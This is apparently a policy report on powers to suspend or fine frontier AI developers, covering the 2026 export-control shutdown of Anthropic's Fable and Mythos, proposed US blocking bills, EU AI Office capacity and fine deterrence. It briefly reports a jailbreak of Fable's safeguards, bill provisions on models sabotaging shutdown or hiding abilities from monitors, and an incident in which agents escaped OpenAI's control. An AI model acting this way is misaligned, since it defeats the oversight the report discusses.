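| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | EU privacy law | Order took effect at once | Service returned after four weeks, with changes |
| Cruise driverless cars, California, 2023 | State permits for autonomous vehicles | 22 days after an accident | Driverless service never returned |
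| Grok, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, 2026 | Laws on illegal online content | Within weeks of the first wide reports | Access returned within about three weeks |

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to stop processing Italians' personal data. It found no legal basis for using such data to train the model, and criticised the lack of an age check. The authority used an emergency procedure that let it act before hearing the company's side. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so the authority also didn't have to wait for another country's regulator to take the lead. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

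Two weeks later the authority listed what OpenAI had to change, and the service returned on 28 April. OpenAI had added clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data, and a question about the user's age. Users could still lie about their age, and OpenAI didn't have to retrain the model. The stop led to quick improvements, but the authority left the hardest question, whether the training had been lawful, for later.

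The block also disrupted work. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting round the block rose at the same time. A national block on a popular chatbot seems to inconvenience people briefly before some find ways round it.

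On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect. The department considered the cars an unreasonable risk to the public and said Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

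The department said that Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff in the meetings hadn't mentioned the dragging. The department got the complete recording about ten days after the accident. It wouldn't have needed to depend on a company's video call if it had been entitled to take the original data on the first day.

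Because Cruise needed a permit to operate, the department could stop it by suspending the permit. It didn't have to persuade a court or threaten a fine. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days after the suspension, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's loss of public trust and high costs also contributed to that decision.

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it the next day, both under rules against illegal online content. The Philippines followed within the week. Around 14 January, xAI said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, and Indonesia restored it with conditions on 1 February.

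The blocks were only part of the pressure on the company. British and Californian authorities had also opened investigations, and it faced worldwide criticism. Users could get round the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Even so, three governments with no special AI regulator acted before the European Commission, which opened a formal investigation on 26 January.

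In each of these cases, officials could see and describe the harm without testing a model. They could also identify a service to switch off, and the companies behind ChatGPT and Grok could make acceptable changes within weeks. None of this would be true of a frontier model that a company uses only in-house, or of a hidden flaw in Heron's safeguards. For either of these, a regulator needs experts to collect evidence before it can justify a stop.

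### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. In June, about 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

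If each evaluation took 80 weeks of specialist work, as assumed earlier for CAISI, the safety team's 38 members could complete about 22 a year by working only on evaluations for 48 weeks each. That is fewer than the 30 in the earlier example. The team must also read model reports, hold dialogues and investigate incidents, so in practice it could run far fewer.

The AI Office doesn't have to test every model, though. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early use of the powers, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. This is the right priority for catastrophic risk, but it would leave fewer people for the AI products that the Omnibus has just transferred to the office.

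The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which would bring the total to 183 if nobody left. Whether it gets them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank that also signed the open letter, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

Headcount is also only a rough measure of expertise. A lawyer can judge whether a model report covers every required topic, but it takes a specialist to notice that an attack test was too easy. Christoph finds that independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models are even scarcer than officials. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and can call on experts from the scientists' panel. Rules published on EUR-Lex let national market surveillance authorities use the same panel, so its 60 part-time scientists, most of whom have academic jobs, may have to help the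 AI Office and 27 countries at once.

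## Who should be able to block a frontier model, and within what limits?

More than three months after its first formal requests, the AI Office had not ordered a change to any model. The US government, which has no law on frontier models, got two switched off worldwide in one evening in June 2026. It used export controls, which normally keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign buyers.

### What happened to Fable 5?

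Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes Fable as the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, but Anthropic offered Mythos only to a limited group. On 10 June, Amodei published an essay calling for compulsory testing of frontier models, like that required for cars, aircraft and drugs. He wrote that governments should block or reverse a release that did not meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

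Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that on 12 June, two days after the essay, a Commerce Department directive barred every foreign national from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic argued that an order this broad left it no choice but to shut both models down for everybody, and it did so that night. Its less powerful models stayed available.

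Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order affected people who used the model through other software as well as those who used a chatbot. If a company in Ohio had built Fable into its programming tools and employed an engineer from India, letting that engineer use the tools could have counted as an export.

Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method worked in only one instance, and that other public models would give similar help, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had left alone. The company wrote that if the government treated every developer this way, new releases would essentially stop. Bullock concluded that whether the order was wise depends on whom one believes about the flaw.

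Some critics suspected a political motive for the June order. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose" without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the company is fighting in court. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

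Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition often enough, "eventually a government takes you at your word". The earlier quarrels make it reasonable to suspect a political motive, but they don't prove one. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the order was a punishment or a sincere response to an emergency.

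The government relaxed the ban in stages. In late June it let Anthropic offer Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

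- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The reported terms don't specify how well Fable's safeguards must work, but they do cover future models, which had nothing to do with the flaw. Anthropic also said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. Less than a month earlier, Trump's executive order had expressly rejected compulsory licensing or clearance before release, as Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) notes. Under pressure, Anthropic agreed to something close to what the government had just declined to require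 of all companies.

### What was missing from the export-control order?

The government acted fast, which is valuable in an emergency. But Bullock points out that officials apparently hadn't anticipated the problem, improvised with powers not designed for frontier AI, and gave Anthropic no due process.

Nobody had stated how serious a flaw in a model's safeguards had to be before the government would act. Developers need to know this because every frontier model has some flaw in its safeguards. Heron's developer could at least point to its own limit of 1% of disguised requests, but Anthropic had no figure to meet, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether GPT-5.5 would be next.

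Anthropic also received no formal notice setting out evidence it could respond to. It had some warning, because Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Bove, who cites Politico. But a request is a poor substitute for a written account of the danger and a few days to fix it.

A hearing could have tested Anthropic's main defence fairly easily by having an independent expert try the same method on Fable and GPT-5.5 and compare the results. If both models gave the same help, stopping only one would have achieved little.

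Court review would have been difficult too. The main US export control statute exempts the department's decisions from the general federal law on hearings and judicial review, although a company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution. A company preparing to sell shares to the public, like Anthropic, also has good reason to settle quickly rather than sue.

Export controls were also a poor fit for the danger. The order would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable but barred an Anthropic engineer with a British passport from working on the repair. Criminals lost access only because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone.

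### What would a proper blocking power look like?

A law has to settle whether a model stays on while the government and the developer argue. If an agency can issue the order itself, the model goes off at once and the developer has to argue for its return. If the agency needs a court order, the model stays on until the agency convinces a judge. A temporary order is a compromise that lets the agency stop the model immediately but lapses unless a court confirms it within a set time.

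The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would also license private verifiers, relies on agency orders. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out the steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
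2. A provisional order can then last up to 45 days.
3. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only after making a fresh finding.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

Each order would have to give reasons and state the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. These rules would provide much of what Anthropic lacked in June, though the secretary could still replace a provisional order with a final one without a judge's approval.

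Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would instead give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The homeland security secretary would consult the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary before intervening, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*. Developers would have to be able to stop a model answering, cut off its users and shut it down completely. This revives the requirement that helped make California's SB 1047 controversial. The bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model whose training compute cost over $100 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

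In its June framework, Anthropic offers legislators a menu. An agency would review the developer's reports and the findings of an independent evaluator, and could act on any of four violations:

- The developer hasn't published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator didn't get enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

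The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more frontier models, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests limits on this power. The law could require the agency to sue instead of imposing the remedy itself. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could impose a provisional remedy that expires after a set period unless a court upholds it. The agency could act only on the four violations, not on its own opinion of the risk, and would have to treat equally capable models alike.

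The last two limits would have changed the Fable case most. The government would have needed an evaluator's finding and an explanation of why GPT-5.5 was different. But the limit on the agency's own opinion has a drawback. If the agency had secret intelligence showing that a hostile group was using Heron, it might have to wait for an outside evaluator who couldn't see that intelligence.

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a much narrower draft bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a model could be suspended only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension,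 and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order it.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill was in line with the June framework. The bill does use court enforcement, one of the framework's options. But under the framework, the agency could go to court over a "significant risk", and imminence mattered only for emergency measures. The October bill made imminence a condition for any suspension. Amodei's November plan moved away from that condition, because it would stop a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

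### What did the Senate negotiate?

*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 11 September that the Senate talks began with a broader idea, a duty of care that would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government would be able to block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were the Republican majority leader, John Thune, with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

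Three days later, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test a product. Reuters couldn't find out what would count as "reasonable". Courts work this out in ordinary lawsuits over many cases, after somebody has been harmed. An official deciding whether to block a model next week needs a definition in advance. Without one, the duty of care will leave developers guessing, much as Anthropic was in June.

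The senators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to examine the most powerful models. The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

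| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Trigger | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees since July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | An emergency, including some kinds of model misbehaviour | Introduced in July, not law |
| Senate duty of care | The government, with a role for the courts | Not settled | No agreed bill |
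| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Imminent threat to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage | A company proposal, not law |

Bills that don't pass by 3 January 2027 expire with the current Congress, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules because he considered existing powers adequate. The export-control power that the government used in June therefore remains available.

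### Who could act on a serious risk that isn't imminent?

The designs differ most in a case like the following, whose figures are invented. Heron has been on sale for three months when a licensed verifier finds a new kind of disguised request that gets a dangerous biological answer one time in five. There is no sign that anyone is preparing an attack, and turning the answers into a weapon would take many months. The verifier puts the chance of a $200 billion disaster over the next year at 2%. The developer thinks that estimate is far too high and wants to keep its biology features running while it looks for a fix.

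| Design | Who could act | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as in June | Commerce Department | The same day, but only against foreign users |
| FRONTIER Act, if an existing risk counts as imminent | Commerce secretary | Days, after notice to the developer |
| FRONTIER Act, if an attack must be close | Nobody, through an emergency order | Commerce gets the developer's response within about four weeks |
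| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably nobody | No order |
| Anthropic's June framework, with court enforcement | The agency, by suing | Weeks or months, depending on the judge |
| Anthropic's June framework, with a temporary order | Nobody until the risk is imminent | Immediately after that |
| Anthropic's October draft | Nobody | No order |
| Senate duty of care | Commerce secretary could demand proof and send auditors | Unknown |

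The FRONTIER Act has two rows because its definition of imminent catastrophic risk is ambiguous. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Heron's 2% risk exists today, so the secretary could call it present even though no attack is near. The developer would answer that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless, because every existing risk would qualify. A court could accept either reading, so Congress should clarify the definition before there is an emergency.

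If the developer won that argument, the ordinary procedure would apply. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the verifier would report within a week that its earlier approval no longer held. The developer would then have 21 days to send Commerce its response and the verifier's opinion of that response, so the exchange could take 28 days. Even with both sides of the disagreement documented, Commerce would have no express power to suspend Heron's biology features.

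State attorneys general wouldn't fill this gap. The bill would let those who opted in ask a court to enforce the verification duties, for example if the developer refused to let the verifier see its records. They couldn't ask for a suspension under those provisions simply because Heron was dangerous. They would also usually have to notify the US attorney general first, and a federal lawsuit over the same violation would pause theirs.

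The Kill Switch Act fails for a different reason. Developers would mainly have to report a model's own misconduct, such as sabotaging a shutdown or hiding an ability from its monitors, but Heron is doing what a user asks. The bill would suit a repeat of the Hugging Face breach much better, because an escape from control would count even if no one died. The damage threshold for unintended conduct is also lower, at 10 deaths or $100 million.

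### Does an imminent threat come too late?

A power to block a model only when a threat is imminent could be nearly useless against biological weapons. Attackers plan in secret, so the first evidence of an attack may be sick people. Switching Heron off then would not take back the dangerous answers it had already given.

The warning might also never reach the person who could act on it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Canary Institute's analysis of the FRONTIER Act, notes that only the verifiers of very large developers must refer an imminent risk to the commerce secretary. There are about five such developers. Smaller frontier developers would report incidents to a new under secretary, who would have no duty to pass them on, and the secretary would have no duty to respond. The bill also gives the under secretary no power to demand documents after an incident and no money for the work.

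Supporters of a narrow trigger can answer that a broad one would cover too many models. Almost every capable model adds some risk of a cyberattack, but the same model also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. Blocking a model by mistake can disrupt hospitals, banks and software companies around the world. A narrow bill might also be easier to pass, and other rules could address less urgent dangers through reports, audits and fines.

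That is a good argument for a high bar before switching off a whole model, but it is much weaker for smaller restrictions. In the Heron example, a 2% yearly chance of $200 billion in harm is an expected loss of $4 billion a year, or about $11 million a day. Heron's benefits are $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, so suspending all of it would cost far more than it saved. But if the biology features provide 1% of the benefits, suspending only those would cost about $1.4 million a day. That would be worthwhile even if the verifier had overestimated the risk fivefold, assuming the restriction removed most of the risk.

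The law could therefore match the restriction to the danger. If an independent evaluator found a serious risk, an agency could restrict particular features for, say, 14 days, after which the restriction would lapse unless a judge extended it. A total suspension would still require an imminent threat. Anthropic's June framework includes most of this system, but it reserves temporary orders for imminent risks, which seems too strict a requirement for such a small restriction.

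The October draft is harder to defend because it combines the narrow trigger with a ban on suspension by any other official. In the Heron case, a judge who fully believed the verifier would still have to refuse the suspension. The News International notes that the thresholds are high and that the bill was written by a company it would regulate.

### Could the government use the power to reward its friends?

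The opposite fear is that officials would use a blocking power too freely, or only against companies they disliked. After the Fable order, this fear is not just theoretical. Even a short suspension can do great harm to a developer that depends on government contracts or needs investors to trust its next model, so officials may get what they want merely by mentioning one. While the controls on Anthropic were in place, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal", according to Sobhan.

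Some European lawmakers described Washington's ability to cut off foreign customers' access as a "kill switch" and an argument for Europe to develop its own AI. A published standard wouldn't end Europe's dependence on American models, but with one, a hospital in Lyon would at least know when it might lose access.

Congress could once have tried to reduce favouritism by giving the power to block models to officials whom the president couldn't easily dismiss, but *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 ended such protection for agency officials. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary wouldn't have had it anyway, since the commerce secretary would appoint that person without a fixed term or a Senate vote. This makes the courts more important, because a judge has no stake in a company's quarrel with the Pentagon and can ask why the government stopped one model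 and not a similar one.

A time limit alone would protect a developer less than it seems to. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so a 45-day provisional order could have kept the model unavailable for more than twice as long. Anthropic would have gained more from a right to written reasons and a fast hearing than from the time limit.

Officials could also get around the new law. The FRONTIER Act would be the federal government's only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Commerce Department could say that its next export-control order concerned foreign access, not that risk. Even the October draft, which bars other officials from suspending a model, might not prevent this. The June order suspended access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic then shut the models down for everyone else. A law meant to replace such orders should cover any restriction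 that would in practice force a developer to withdraw a model.

Critics also fear capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to constrain it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suits it. Axios expected Amodei's June proposals to prompt new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to protect its dominance. The October draft is open to the opposite complaint, that Anthropic wrote a rule too weak to constrain its own conduct.

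A blocking power is a poor way to protect a market leader, because the most capable models are the most likely to trigger it, and the first model the government stopped was Anthropic's. The weak trigger is the more serious concern. The draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, so it has the same conflict of interest as the audit bills.

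### Should a federal law replace the state laws?

Every major version of the federal bargain would override some state AI laws, a step called preemption. Many companies and the White House want one national rule instead of differing state laws. Grassroots activists on the left and right want states to remain free to act. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

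The June draft of the Great American AI Act went furthest. ArcaMax reports that it would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The draft's definition of development included a developer's decision about whether a model was safe enough to release. The ban would have displaced the frontier safety laws, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. Bullock notes that no earlier preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so it is unclear how courts would read it.

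The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases, but the bill directly targets the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Senate proposal would also have stopped states from enforcing their own rules on some catastrophic risks, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons.

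Bullock would accept strong federal rules replacing state rules on the same subject, because only the federal government has the specialists, secret intelligence and authority for a task this difficult. The argument is particularly good for blocking powers, because a model that 50 attorneys general could each suspend would be hard to offer anywhere. It is less convincing for disclosure, because a developer can send the same report to Sacramento and Washington with little extra work, and a second reader may notice something the first missed.

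Anthropic's October draft doesn't meet the company's own June condition for overriding state laws, at least on blocking. In June Anthropic wrote that Congress should override those laws only with a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that preemption should be "surgical". The October draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, and in return would create a blocking power that couldn't be used on Heron.

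Democrats have resisted this kind of trade, and from January they will control both houses of Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, but thinks a federal standard could follow. A new bill will need to avoid a flaw in the FRONTIER Act, which, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, does not tie its preemption of state laws to its federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, states might still be unable to enforce their own, leaving developers with no duty to file those reports. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that ends the preemption if the federal duties are struck down.

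## How large must penalties be to change a developer's behaviour?

Blocking a model is an emergency measure. If a developer skips a promised test or reports an incident late, the authorities are more likely to fine the developer. A company that cares mainly about profit will compare that fine with what it gains by breaking the rule.

The economist Gary Becker set out this comparison in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A penalty deters such a company if:

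*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the company will have to pay, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from the breach.

Suppose Heron's developer could release the model a month early by skipping an attack test, and the extra month is worth $300 million. The developer has an annual turnover of $50 billion and estimates a 30% chance of being fined if it skips the test. These figures are invented. A $1 million fine would cost it $0.3 million on average, a thousandth of the gain, so it would skip the test. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, or $450 million on average, so it would run the test. If the chance of a fine fell below 20%, the larger fine would cost less than $300 million on average and would no longer deter it.

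Becker noticed that a government can spend less on inspectors if it raises the fine, because a larger fine (*F*) makes up for a lower chance of being caught (*p*). *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) discusses the limits of this approach. A company can't pay more than it owns, and very large fines can make companies too cautious.

In the basic model, the best fine equals the harm divided by the chance of a sanction. If the early release caused $60 million of expected harm and the chance of a sanction was 30%, that fine would be $200 million. The developer would still release early and pay $60 million on average, and society would benefit overall. This works when officials can measure the harm, but nobody knows the expected harm from a skipped attack test. If a legislature wants every developer to run the test, the expected fine has to exceed what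 a developer gains by skipping it.

### What are the maximum fines?

The EU's limits come from Articles 99 and 101 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke. California's come from the text of SB 53 in AGORA, New York's from the State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), and Illinois's from a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The last two columns of the table apply each limit to Heron's developer.

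| Breach | Legal maximum | Heron's developer would pay at most | Chance of a fine needed to outweigh $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: banned practices, such as social scoring | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | $3.5 billion | 9% |
| EU: main duties for high-risk AI systems | €15 million or 3% | $1.5 billion | 20% |
| EU: misleading a national authority or notified body | €7.5 million or 1% | $500 million | 60% |
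| EU: duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | $1.5 billion | 20% |
| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million for one violation | Not even 100% |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million for a first violation | Not even 100% |

The EU maximum for large companies is the higher of the two figures. For small companies, Article 99 sets it at the lower one, so if the maker of the CV tool had a turnover of €10 million, it would risk a fine of at most €300,000 for breaking the main duties.

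Turnover is only a rough guide to how much a developer could gain by breaking the rules. The EU bases its maximum fine on the previous year's turnover, which can be far too low a figure for a company that is growing fast. If Heron's developer had a turnover of $5 billion last year, the maximum is $150 million, half the gain from the early release. A start-up with billions from investors but no sales would face a fine of at most €15 million in the EU. In California it would face no fine under SB 53's penalty clause, which covers only large frontier developers, although the law also requires smaller ones to report incidents.

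The US limits were originally higher. Amendments to SB 53 cut its limit from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's limits were ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have limited penalties to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If Heron's computing had cost $1 billion, a first fine could have reached $100 million. A 30% chance of that fine amounts to $30 million on average, so even SB 1047's fines wouldn't have stopped the early release.

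A prosecutor in California could ask for more than $1 million by alleging several violations, such as a skipped test, a misleading system card and an unreported incident. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, but with a 30% chance of a penalty, a court would have to find 1,000 of them for the expected penalty to match the $300 million gain.

Small fines may still be enough to make developers meet cheap duties. If publishing a missing summary costs $50,000, a 30% chance of a $1 million fine gives the developer a good reason to publish it. The same fine gives it almost no reason to postpone a profitable release.

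### What does it cost to withhold information?

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a developer of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for refusing to answer the AI Office. The same limit applies to misleading answers, to refusing to let officials test a model, and to breaches of the main duties. Christoph instead gives the limit for refusing to answer as 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, which matches the Article 99 limit for misleading national authorities and notified bodies.

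The difference matters because a developer may hide evidence if hiding it costs less than the breach. For example, again with invented figures, the CV tool breaks the rules and the Irish authority asks for the test data. If the developer answers honestly, it faces a 50% chance of a fine of 3% of turnover, or 1.5% on average. If it sends false data, it faces a 10% chance that the authority discovers both offences and fines it 4% in total, or 0.4% on average.

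The authority would have to catch more than 37.5% of such lies to make honesty cheaper than lying. If lying also carried a 3% fine, as it does under Article 101, that threshold would fall to 25%. Raising the fine for lying therefore helps, but the authority still needs a way to check the answers, such as testing the tool itself.

### Why do the maximum fines mislead?

Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, and companies can spend years challenging one in court. EU data protection law has the longest enforcement record, and its limit of 4% of turnover is higher than the AI Act's limit for models. In May 2023, Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The fine was the largest under the law at the time, but it was only about 1% of Meta's turnover. The authority had opened the inquiry almost three years earlier, and Meta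 appealed.

Luxembourg's authority fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021, and a court took until March 2025 to rule on Amazon's challenge. Ireland's authority can't collect a fine until the courts have confirmed it. By early 2026 the Irish authority had imposed more than €4 billion in fines since 2020 and collected about €20 million.

Some fines may never be paid. France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs from the internet for face recognition, more than €90 million in total. The company has no office in the EU, and the authorities have had little success collecting the money.

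The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, but the first one, against X in December 2025, was €120 million. Large fines on American companies also risk US retaliation. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under another platform law, the Digital Markets Act. A developer that expects such threats to make the Commission hesitate will assume a lower *p*.

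These delays and reductions change the result for Heron. If the Commission imposes a quarter of the maximum, roughly the share Meta was fined, the fine is $375 million. If appeals delay payment for five years and the developer can double its money in that time, the fine is equivalent to about $188 million today. The early release would then be profitable even if the developer were certain to be fined.

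The Commission can reduce the benefit of delay by making a company that appeals either pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, as it usually does. Under Article 101, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so an appeal carries some risk. The article requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach, but doesn't mention the developer's gain. Article 99 expressly allows national authorities to consider the gain from a breach involving a high-risk AI system. The Commission should also estimate the gain, and publish its estimate when it announces a fine.

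### Has any developer paid a fine under an AI safety law?

By early December 2026, the European Commission had not announced a fine against any model developer under the AI Act, and the laws in New York and Illinois had not taken effect. That leaves California, where a dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect.

In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, its first model with that rating. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required extra safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have added them.

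OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also said it had no definitive test for this independence and relied on substitutes. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public penalty has followed.

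The case suggests that *p* may be low under SB 53, because a prosecutor has to prove that a developer broke a framework that the developer wrote and can reinterpret. Legislators could borrow a rule from insurance law, where courts often read an unclear clause against the company that drafted it. Developers would then have a reason to write their frameworks clearly.

There are also few possible enforcers. Only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York's and Illinois's laws expressly rule out private lawsuits. If the one busy office responsible for enforcement in a state decides not to act, a developer will not be fined under that state's law.

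In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which had happened four months earlier. The attorney general had announced an investigation in August. A subpoena followed at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

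The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models and tested them in an environment with known flaws. It also alleges that the company missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

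The complaint's title page cites two laws much older than SB 53, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisances. The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count many violations. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 275,000 violations of that law and a similar one on advertising. An appeal court later reduced the total to $302 million.

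An old consumer law might produce a larger fine than a law written for frontier models. But it is hard to predict how a judge will count violations when the alleged wrong is a badly supervised experiment. Other states may try the same approach. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a joint letter in which the coalition argues that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws.

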